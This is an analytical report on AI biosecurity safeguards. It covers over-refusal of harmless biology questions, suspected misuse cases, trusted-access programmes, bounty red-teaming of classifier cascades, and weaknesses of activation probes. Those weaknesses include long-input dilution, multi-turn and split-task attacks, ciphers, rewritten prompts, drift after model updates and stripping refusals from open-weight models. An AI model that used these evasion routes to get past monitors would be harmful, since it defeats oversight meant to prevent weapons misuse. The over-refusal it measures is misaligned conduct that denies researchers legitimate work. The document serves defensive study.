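At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many queries and the Fable figure also covers cybersecurity and other restricted areas. The evidence on Fable concerns the whole safeguard and the rules behind it rather than a probe, since Anthropic describes Fable's biology classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems" without mentioning probes.

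*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports how often the safeguards interrupted outside testers' work before Anthropic loosened the biology rules. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a set of ten tests, found that Fable fell back in about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions. Fable refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer-based tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

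Vals AI also tested Fable on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Accuracy was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The gap consists of questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. Blocking those questions on Fable probably kept little from anyone, since Opus, which had lighter safeguards, answered them.

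*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test, reports blocks by subject. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to give Fable 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight MMLU subjects.

| Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
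| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes that Fable blocked. The headline rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects, since half of the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine. The author also concludes that the classifier blocks school biology more than virology, but it blocked all 15 questions in the first and 11 of 15 in the second, a difference that could be chance. The difference between those two subjects and mathematics or philosophy is far too large to be chance.

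Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote on X that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. We can't estimate the false alarm rate from such complaints, because people rarely post about questions that went through.

### What changed in August 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own testing. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) attributes the figure to the company and describes the change as a rewrite of the safeguards, not a removal.

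Anthropic gives no starting rate, so the rate that remains after an 85% reduction is unknown. The figure also counts all biology fallbacks, including those that Anthropic intends. Fable still falls back on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says that it isn't yet usable for professional biology research. If 85 of every 100 fallbacks had come from people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or homework, and the other 15 from researchers, Anthropic could have achieved the whole reduction by letting the first group through, with no change for researchers.

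Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that the company's most capable model currently blocks life science research tasks. It also presents protein-design results from a combination of the company's Mythos and Opus models, which show the kind of help researchers were missing.

Comparisons between versions also depend on what the developer calls a false positive. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines one as a use that the classifier is not intended to block, so blocking a virologist's harmless question is not a false positive if the policy is to block virology. Changing the policy can also raise or lower the count. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the new model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. That figure doesn't apply to biology, for which the same announcement offers scientists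 an access programme.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no number. According to the page, one false alarm can affect more than one answer because the conversation stays on Opus after a fallback until the user switches back. After the switch, the original request may trigger the safeguard again because it is still part of the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and Claude's stored memory, so a biologist can be blocked because of a paper Claude has just opened.

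Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before Fable has written anything, even when a researcher's question is innocent. Similar blocks in cybersecurity are free. Anthropic says it charges for the biology blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and because false positives are rarer in biology.

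## Documented cases of suspected misuse and the question of who may ask

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. The report gives information about the people involved, whereas traffic statistics do not show who sent a flagged request or what that person plans to do with the answer.

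Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm. The cases are therefore evidence of worrying research and hidden access to Claude, but none is a confirmed attempt to make a weapon.

### The five cases

In May 2026, a biological safety classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, and is dual use. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic found this worrying enough to investigate, although the classifier had already blocked every exchange about the application.

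The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Its developers had also arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research, even though the application had been blocked.

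Also in May, Anthropic discovered a researcher who was planning experiments on how highly pathogenic avian influenza adapts to mammals. The researcher seemed to belong to a credible institution but connected from an unsupported region and hid that location. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

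Anthropic attributes the researcher's use of weaker models to its classifiers, which block such research on its stronger models. That may well be right, but the published account mentions no failed attempt to use a stronger model. The researcher might have chosen Sonnet 4 for its price or out of habit, and switched to Haiku 4.5 only after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.

Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The draft covered the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The research concerned genes that help these viruses evade the immune system, and the application focused on weakening a virus. The classifiers did not block it, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade the immune system.

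The remaining cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. Some of the molecules act on targets linked to paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports.

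The classifier let most of this work through because it was designed to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, a violation it could establish without knowing what the users intended.

Some coverage made the safeguards look more effective than they were. The physician Gounder (2026) wrote in the subtitle of *Anthropic report* that Anthropic had blocked "five concerning chats", but Anthropic describes a classifier blocking the requests in question only in the chikungunya case. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* took Anthropic's caveat that capability tests cannot show whether anyone would use a model to develop weapons and applied it to the cases.

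Anthropic does not credit an activation probe in any of the five biology cases. It attributes the blocking to a "biological safety classifier" and the wider discoveries to its investigators. The classifier could include a probe, as Anthropic's production cascade does, but the case descriptions don't confirm this. The cases therefore show the process surrounding a detector but don't measure how well probes work. Anthropic is more specific about cybersecurity, where it expanded its "probe detections" to cover high-risk behaviour it found by analysing 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse.

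### What one exchange leaves out

Much of the evidence that made these users look suspicious came from outside any single exchange. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application shared infrastructure with accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The chikungunya application came through a platform whose other customers included virologists at military institutions. Even a detector that classifies virology text well has no access to either fact if its only input is the application.

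A user can also conceal a project's purpose by dividing it into ordinary tasks. The clearest examples in Anthropic's report involve conventional weapons, where several groups hid what they were doing by spreading the work over many sessions. In a surveillance malware case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the user broke the work into smaller pieces. A probe that scores one exchange at a time would probably have the same difficulty with biological work divided this way.

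Monitoring a user's whole activity helps because weak signals can add up. If each conversation is *r* times as likely to come from a malicious user as from a legitimate one, then *n* conversations change the odds as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times r^n$$

Suppose that one user in 100,000 is malicious and that *r* is 2 (both figures are invented). One conversation raises the odds of malice to about 1 to 50,000, which is too low to justify much. Ten conversations raise the odds to about 1 to 100, and twenty raise them to about 10 to 1.

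This calculation assumes that each conversation provides independent evidence, which is rarely true of scientists' conversations. An influenza researcher will have twenty conversations about influenza in an ordinary week. Once the researcher's field is clear from the first, the other nineteen may add almost nothing. If a probe reacts to the subject, adding up its scores would make a long career in virology look like proof of bad intentions.

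Judging users by affiliation has the same weakness. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so blocking everyone at those institutions would mostly have stopped harmless work.

An account may not correspond to one person. The orthopoxvirus application came from a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that combined all of that account's conversations would have mixed one customer's virology with the others' work. Conversely, someone who uses several accounts leaves only part of the record in each. If the developer has agreed not to store a customer's conversations, a monitor may have no past conversations to combine.

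Even a complete record might not reveal the purpose of the research. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If such a researcher used a chatbot today, their questions and stated intentions could be sincere even though the programme was making weapons.

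### From a flag to a response

A flag only says that something may be wrong, and the developer has to decide what to do about it. The right decision depends on how much the response would hurt an innocent user. Let *p* be the probability that the flagged user is malicious, *B* the harm that the response prevents if so, and *C* the harm that it does if the user is innocent. On average, the response does more good than harm when

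$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If refusing one answer harms an innocent user by 1 unit, and stopping a malicious user prevents 10,000 units of harm, refusal is worthwhile when more than 0.01% of flags are correct. If a ban harms an innocent user by 1,000 units and prevents the same amount of harm, more than about 9% of flags have to be correct. With these invented numbers, a detector whose flags are correct 2% of the time is accurate enough to justify automatic refusals, but not automatic bans.

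An innocent user who is refused loses one answer and perhaps the time it takes to rephrase the question. Refusal may prevent little harm if the user can go elsewhere, as the customers of the chikungunya platform could.

Falling back to a weaker model, as Claude Fable 5 does with Opus 5, makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets an answer. Users may hardly notice the difference on everyday questions about symptoms or homework, but researchers may notice it more. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide, advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, since changing models partway through a project makes the results harder to reproduce.

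The protection from fallback depends on how much the weaker model can do. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less able than Fable 5 to help a malicious user, but Opus 5 wrote the orthopoxvirus application. Fallback may prevent users from getting the most advanced help, but someone who needs a competent draft of a research plan can still get one.

Human review lets the developer use information that the detector lacks. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Investigators then study the user's activity and, if the evidence is good enough, work out who is behind it. After a false alarm, the user may still get every answer, but a stranger has read their work. If a system raises 500 flags in a million exchanges and each takes ten minutes to review, a reviewer needs about 83 hours for every million exchanges.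 Ten minutes is also too slow to stop an answer while the model is writing it, so review can complement an automatic block but not replace it.

**A ban** harms an innocent user the most, because they lose Claude for every purpose, including work unrelated to biology. It may affect a determined evader much less. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned under new identities, which an honest scientist would probably not try to do. Bans therefore work best when someone has checked the evidence first and the developer can also make it hard to open new accounts.

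### How much to block by default

Developers also have to decide what a detector should look for. One option is to block broad areas of dual-use biology for everyone, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. The company argued that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and the broad block let people in other fields use the model straight away.

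Even after the August revision, Anthropic's classifier blocks some requests that are very likely benign, a band the company calls a safety margin. A margin makes sense if a missed attack is far worse than a refused question and nobody can place the boundary between benign and harmful requests exactly. The burden falls almost entirely on people who work near that boundary, such as virologists and toxicologists.

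In *Anthropic Park*, an essay for the group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson argues that enhancing viruses in the way the chikungunya application proposed cannot produce anything useful for people, and that the only reason to do it today is to threaten or cause harm. If he is right, strictly blocking such requests would not hold back useful research. Anthropic disagrees, and says that similar research could certainly help to develop vaccines and treatments. Wain-Hobson also infers a hidden agenda from the operator's persistence. That is possible, but a commercial platform has an obvious reason to restore service to its customers whatever their research is for.

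The opposite position is to block only clear help with weapons. The classifier in the venom and toxin cases roughly followed this policy. The policy's main advantage is that it allows medical research. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, was developed from research on the toxic components of snake venom, and a classifier that blocked all venom research would hinder the search for similar drugs. Narrow rules are also easier to explain to users and to turn into training examples.

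A narrow rule mainly catches people who reveal what they are doing, and Anthropic argues that these are often the less sophisticated users. A list of known weapons also gives little protection against new ones. These weaknesses matter more as models become able to help experts, because an expert's dangerous request may contain nothing that the rule prohibits.

Neither a broad block nor a narrow one can distinguish between users who type the same words. The third position is to keep a strict default for the public, check who users are, and relax the safeguard for those who pass. Anthropic now considers this the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities. OpenAI has a similar policy and argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that advanced AI should give an advantage to the people who prevent and respond to biological threats. Vetting users helps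 to do that by giving defenders access that a universal block would deny to everyone.

The avian influenza researcher apparently worked at a credible institution, and the chikungunya project was meant for a grant application, so vetting that confirmed only that users were real scientists with real affiliations might have approved the people behind both projects. Vetting also has to establish whether an institution can be trusted with a particular kind of research, which takes political and scientific judgement.

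As Gounder emphasises, no law settles the matter for developers, and Anthropic acted voluntarily. Another company could choose the narrow rule, and users whom Anthropic blocks could switch to its model or to an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's filters.

### Trusted access for life scientists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. The programme has opened up quickly. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*, and in early September the programme was open by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply for access to its most capable model for biological research.

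When Anthropic activated its first CBRN protections in May 2025, it already exempted some users from the classifiers. Staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. Projects funded under Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* may also qualify for exemptions if they are likely to trigger the biology classifiers.

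OpenAI separates access to its general models from access to its specialised one. For the general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets these conditions:

- The applicant has a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply for the organisation.
- The research fits the institution's mission, and the organisation uses the access only for the purposes in its approved application.
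- The organisation has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access.
- It reports any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours.

The conditions about staff matter because checking an institution once does not reveal what each employee will do later. They also move part of the monitoring from OpenAI to the institution, which knows its own researchers and projects. This depends on the institution being honest, so the conditions would do little to stop an institution that was itself running a weapons programme.

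The specialised model is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI released in April 2026 as a research preview for selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the company reserves it for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements must apply for access, while laboratories at US universities can use a separate academic plan.

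### Privacy, fairness and scientific freedom

Scientists must give up some privacy for trusted access. Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor them for safety. A biologist's conversations may contain unpublished results or ideas for a patent. In the September cases, for example, Anthropic's investigators learned about a state research programme from progress reports that a scientist had written with Claude. Anthropic presents this kind of insight as a benefit because it could give governments early warning of dangerous research.

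Anthropic replies that it can't identify misuse without keeping some data, and the chikungunya platform did use a service without data retention to hide its content. The company also plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring runs on conversations stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This would suit a probe or a classifier, because neither needs a person to read the conversation, but investigating a flag would be harder without seeing the text. Until the system is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep their existing no-retention agreements when they use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

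The programmes may also favour scientists who are already well placed. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only universities in the United States, and its other routes suit organisations with compliance staff and a business agreement. An independent researcher, or a small laboratory in a country OpenAI does not serve, may do equally valuable work but have no way to apply. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but offers relief only to select institutions with service agreements with the company.

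A developer can verify an established institution much more reliably than a stranger with an email address, and starting with a small group lets the developer find problems before admitting more people. These are good reasons to limit access temporarily. They weaken if the most capable models become standard tools in biology while the same laboratories are still excluded, because those laboratories would fall behind for reasons unrelated to the danger of their research.

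Anthropic has an additional conflict of interest because it now does biology itself while deciding which other biologists may use its best models. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments near San Francisco and earlier bought the firm Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. The conflict is a reason to let outsiders check admissions and refusals, though it does not show that Anthropic treats anyone unfairly.

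The objection about scientific freedom is that a private company gains influence over which questions researchers can pursue. OpenAI limits participants to the purposes in their approved application, although research often goes in unplanned directions. It can also suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. A laboratory that depends on the model would have little protection if a false alarm led to a suspension.

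Developers can answer that they are restricting only a tool, and that scientists can continue their research by other means. Universities and funders also already place conditions on dangerous experiments. But a university's biosafety committee can usually discuss a project with the scientist before deciding, while a classifier blocks a request within seconds. A quick appeal to a person with the relevant expertise would reduce that difference and give the developer reliable labels for the borderline cases on which its classifiers most need training.

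## How the safeguard holds up under attack and under change

Stored attacks can't adapt to a detector, so Anthropic ran a bounty programme to test its production cascade against people who could change their approach. HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes for security flaws, supported it. Participants got access to the guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eight questions about CBRN weapons. They had to find one way of prompting that drew detailed answers to all eight, and could earn up to about $35,000.

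An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the rubric score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts in about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. The attempts averaged nearly two a minute, so many were probably scripted.

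No attack succeeded on all eight questions, so Anthropic claims that nobody found a universal jailbreak. That claim depends on a strict definition of "universal". Sharma and colleagues used a looser one, under which a jailbreak is universal if it consistently works on a majority of the questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on six or seven of the eight, so it would probably be universal by their definition.

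Attacks that get past a safeguard can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, using two attacks of a kind that had beaten older classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers can look for methods that reduce the model's ability less.

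### One vulnerability against thirteen

Anthropic had already run similar campaigns against three earlier designs. The rates in the table are per million attempts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One external classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
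| Cascade of two external classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals do not come from the paper. They assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. For the cascade with a probe, the upper limit is the rate at which red-teamers would find one vulnerability or none only 2.5% of the time. If μ is the expected number in 198,000 attempts, then

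$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)=0.025, \qquad \mu\approx 5.57$$

which is 28 per million attempts. This is higher than the rate measured for the oldest design.

Red-teaming gives only weak evidence that the cascade with a probe is harder to break than the oldest design. Red-teamers made far fewer attempts on the cascade, so even if the two systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in them would be in the cascade. The evidence that it is harder to break than the cascade of two external classifiers is weaker still. At that system's vulnerability rate, the 198,000 attempts on the cascade with a probe would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Anthropic would need nearly 8 million attempts on each of these two cascades to have an 80% chance of confirming a real difference as large as the measured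 one.

The red-teaming therefore produced little evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break, and none that it made the system easier to break. The latter matters because the probe saves so much compute.

The evidence for an earlier change is somewhat better. The three newer designs all judge the answer in the context of the request, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the oldest design, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. This evidence is still borderline, because the systems were grouped after the results were known.

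The uncertainty is larger than these calculations suggest. The vulnerabilities are not independent, since one red-teamer with a good idea can find several related ones. The campaigns also differed. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with rubrics, and reduced the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice should have made the attackers more effective, but the lower rewards may have discouraged some from submitting partial successes.

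Cunningham and colleagues also note that the quickest discovery of a vulnerability took longer for the cascade with a probe than for any other system. But red-teamers found only one vulnerability in that cascade and 13 in the oldest design, and a larger number of discoveries is more likely to include an early one. Times for universal jailbreaks also vary widely. The four found in the oldest design took an average of 27 hours, by the red-teamers' own reports, and the only one found in the single exchange classifier took 100 hours.

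Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours of testing the cascade with a probe is compatible with a true average of one every 580 hours or so. Bounty participants also found none in the previous cascade, despite making nearly three times as many attempts, but experts outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no results from such experts for the cascade with a probe, so it is unclear whether that cascade would resist them any better.

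### Conversations unlike the training data

A probe can also fail without an attack, when a conversation differs from its training data. The best evidence is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They monitor for cyber misuse, not CBRN misuse, and cover only the user's prompt.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and then tested them on other kinds of prompt. For the long ones, they surrounded a request with whole repositories of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives results for five of the probes:

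| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long training examples | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |

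A plain average over tokens dilutes a short request in a long prompt. An attention probe should do better because it learns to give important tokens more weight, but the weights must add up to 1, so a long prompt can still dilute the request. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request has 93% of the total weight in a prompt of 3,000 tokens but only 4% in a prompt of 900,000.

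The rolling attention probe avoids this by weighting tokens only within ten-token windows and using the highest-scoring window. Trained only on short prompts, it still caught 97% of the long attacks. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for so many tokens do not fit in the training chips' memory.

Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long inputs, because each additional window is another chance for one. The linear probe with a moving average caught nearly all the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. One of the more elaborate designs flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

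This is relevant to Anthropic's cascade, which also acts as soon as a running score gets high enough. Anthropic trains its probe to keep even the highest scores low in harmless exchanges, which should help. Its probe also reads every layer, unlike the probes Kramár and colleagues tested. But the offline tests of Anthropic's probe did not include prompts of several hundred thousand tokens.

A developer could easily miss such a weakness. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on 12 public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news, where the training and test examples were alike. Attention probes were among the best on these datasets. A developer who chose a design from those results alone might have deployed one that misses almost nine out of ten long attacks.

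Multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become malicious over several messages, were difficult to detect even with the better designs. The rolling attention probe missed about a quarter of them. Its training data included only 41 such attacks, so more examples might help. Harmful projects split into ordinary tasks across separate conversations would be even harder to detect.

Kramár and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to other kinds of misuse. Their findings about long inputs probably do, because the arithmetic that dilutes the signal is the same for any subject. A CBRN safeguard will also have to handle long inputs, such as when a biologist attaches a stack of papers. The exact error rates may not carry over, because harmful cyber requests resemble everyday programming and requests about nerve agents have no such everyday counterpart.

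### Text that the model cannot read

To test what probes can detect when a model does not understand the text, He et al. encoded harmful and harmless conversations in five simple ciphers that Llama 3.1 could not read. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 57% and 67%, not much better than guessing. After the researchers trained the model to read the ciphers, without changing the probes, the AUROCs rose to between 96% and 99%.

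The poor result is less alarming than it looks, because a model can do little to fulfil a request it cannot read. The experiment covers only the two extremes, and the more dangerous cases are probably between them, where a model understands enough to help but its activations differ from those in the probe's training data.

The probe built by He and colleagues did well overall, but it was less accurate on ciphers than on plain text. On plain text, it had an AUROC of 99.9%, which means it ranked about 1 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless conversations wrongly. On the ciphers that the model had learned, it ranked 11 to 29 in 1,000 wrongly. The difference in accuracy could be considerable at a strict threshold.

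These conversations were also fixed in advance. Attackers who optimize against a probe can defeat it, and He and colleagues did not test this.

### When the model changes

In the cipher experiment, the old probes kept working after the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data). According to He and colleagues, this is a practical advantage when customers fine-tune a hosted model and the developer cannot keep their data. But probes do not always work this well after fine-tuning.

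Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on several open models and reused them without retraining after routine updates to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did little harm, but fine-tuning often made the probes unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether the model refuses or complies were fairly stable. Even if one probe still works after an update, a developer therefore cannot assume that a CBRN probe will too.

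Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and uses the paired activations to fit a correction that lets the developer use the old probe on the new model. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But the standard for success was low, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring the AUROC above 70%. A CBRN probe with an AUROC of 70% would be of little use at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

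Even a stable AUROC does not guarantee that the safeguard still works, because an update can shift all the scores without changing their order. Suppose the scores of harmless exchanges are normally distributed with mean −3 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of zero then flags 0.13% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags 2.3%, about 17 times as many. A downward shift would let more attacks through, which is worse because users would not complain about it.

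The size of the effect varies between updates. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* discusses work by Das and Fioretto, who trained probes on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to the version trained to follow instructions. Accuracy fell at most layers, and they advise retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after updates. On the same pair of models, *Operating-Point Failure* found that the false-positive rate at the old threshold stayed within the study's twofold limit.

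Developers can also make a probe less reliable by using its score to train the model, because the model may learn to produce a low score without giving up the unwanted behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares probes that stay fixed during such training with probes that researchers refit to keep the score informative as the model changes. A developer who uses probes in training could also keep a separate one for monitoring.

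Another idea is to design probes that depend less on the details of one model. The probe in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reads the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts, rather than the activations themselves. If an update only rotates all the activations together, the angles stay the same and the probe still works. An update that changes which prompts have similar activations would make the probe less reliable.

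### Once the weights are public

A hosted probe runs on the developer's servers alongside the model, so people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave it out. Publishing the probe with the model would not help, because users could leave it off. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can add its own probe, but this protects only that service.

The model's training to refuse does come with the weights, but users can remove it. Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US research institute. In an interview published in October 2026, she said that several open-weight models her team had recently tested were quite comparable in capability to frontier models. She called removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost" and thinks many capable actors could do it.

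Guerra also cautions that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent. Her team showed that people can remove the safeguards, but not that removing them would lead to a usable weapon.

A developer who finds a weakness in a hosted safeguard can retrain the probe or tighten the threshold for all users at once. Developers of open-weight models cannot do this because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall a model after its release. Testing before release is therefore especially important, but current practice is poor. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches to evaluating such models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only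 one family met all four proposals, and most met none.

How much misuse a probe on a hosted model prevents depends partly on which models other developers have released. The probe may make a real difference if no open model can give the same dangerous help. If an open model is just as capable, a determined user can switch to it, and the probe mostly stops people who lack the skill or patience to switch.

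### Keeping the safeguard working

One way developers of hosted models can respond to these weaknesses is to combine detectors, as Anthropic's cascade does. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error rate by letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the uncertainty ranges of most combinations they tried overlapped.

Detectors used in combination may also miss the same harmful prompts. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts to get them past a monitor. The rolling attention probe missed 42% of these prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used alone as a classifier, missed 21%. The researchers conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

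Retraining is the obvious response to a new attack or a new model, and it takes little compute with probes, but checking the retrained probe is harder. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth, a developer needs roughly 100 false alarms, which takes about 100,000 harmless exchanges. A large service collects that many quickly, but measuring missed attacks requires labelled harmful examples, which are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up fitting the safeguard to a limited set of cases.

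They therefore recommend regular red-teaming by people. This is slow, and the results do not automatically apply to a newer model, which needs a new probe. The campaign that found one high-risk vulnerability, for example, tested a probe trained for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeating 1,736 hours of work for every release would be difficult, so a developer may have to run a short campaign each time and a long one after major changes.

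The details of a bounty programme affect what it finds. Cunningham and colleagues got better submissions after they gave participants practice questions with the grading rubrics. Anthropic also paid slightly more for each answer with at least 75% of the detail that an unguarded model would give, which encouraged people to keep improving an attack after it first worked. Even so, a maximum of about $35,000 limits how long a professional will keep trying for an uncertain reward, a limit that a government-backed team would not have.

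Outside testers can go further, as the experts who broke the earlier cascade did. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the non-profit FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the system. Such testing is most useful if the developer publishes the findings for each version, including the failures. Otherwise, a bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreaks can give a misleading picture.

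During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifier could work as jailbreaks. Even an accurate probe can't prevent misuse if a bug keeps part of the conversation from reaching it, or if the server doesn't act on its alarm. Developers therefore have to test the complete system as users encounter it, and repeat the test even after changes that don't alter the model or the probe.

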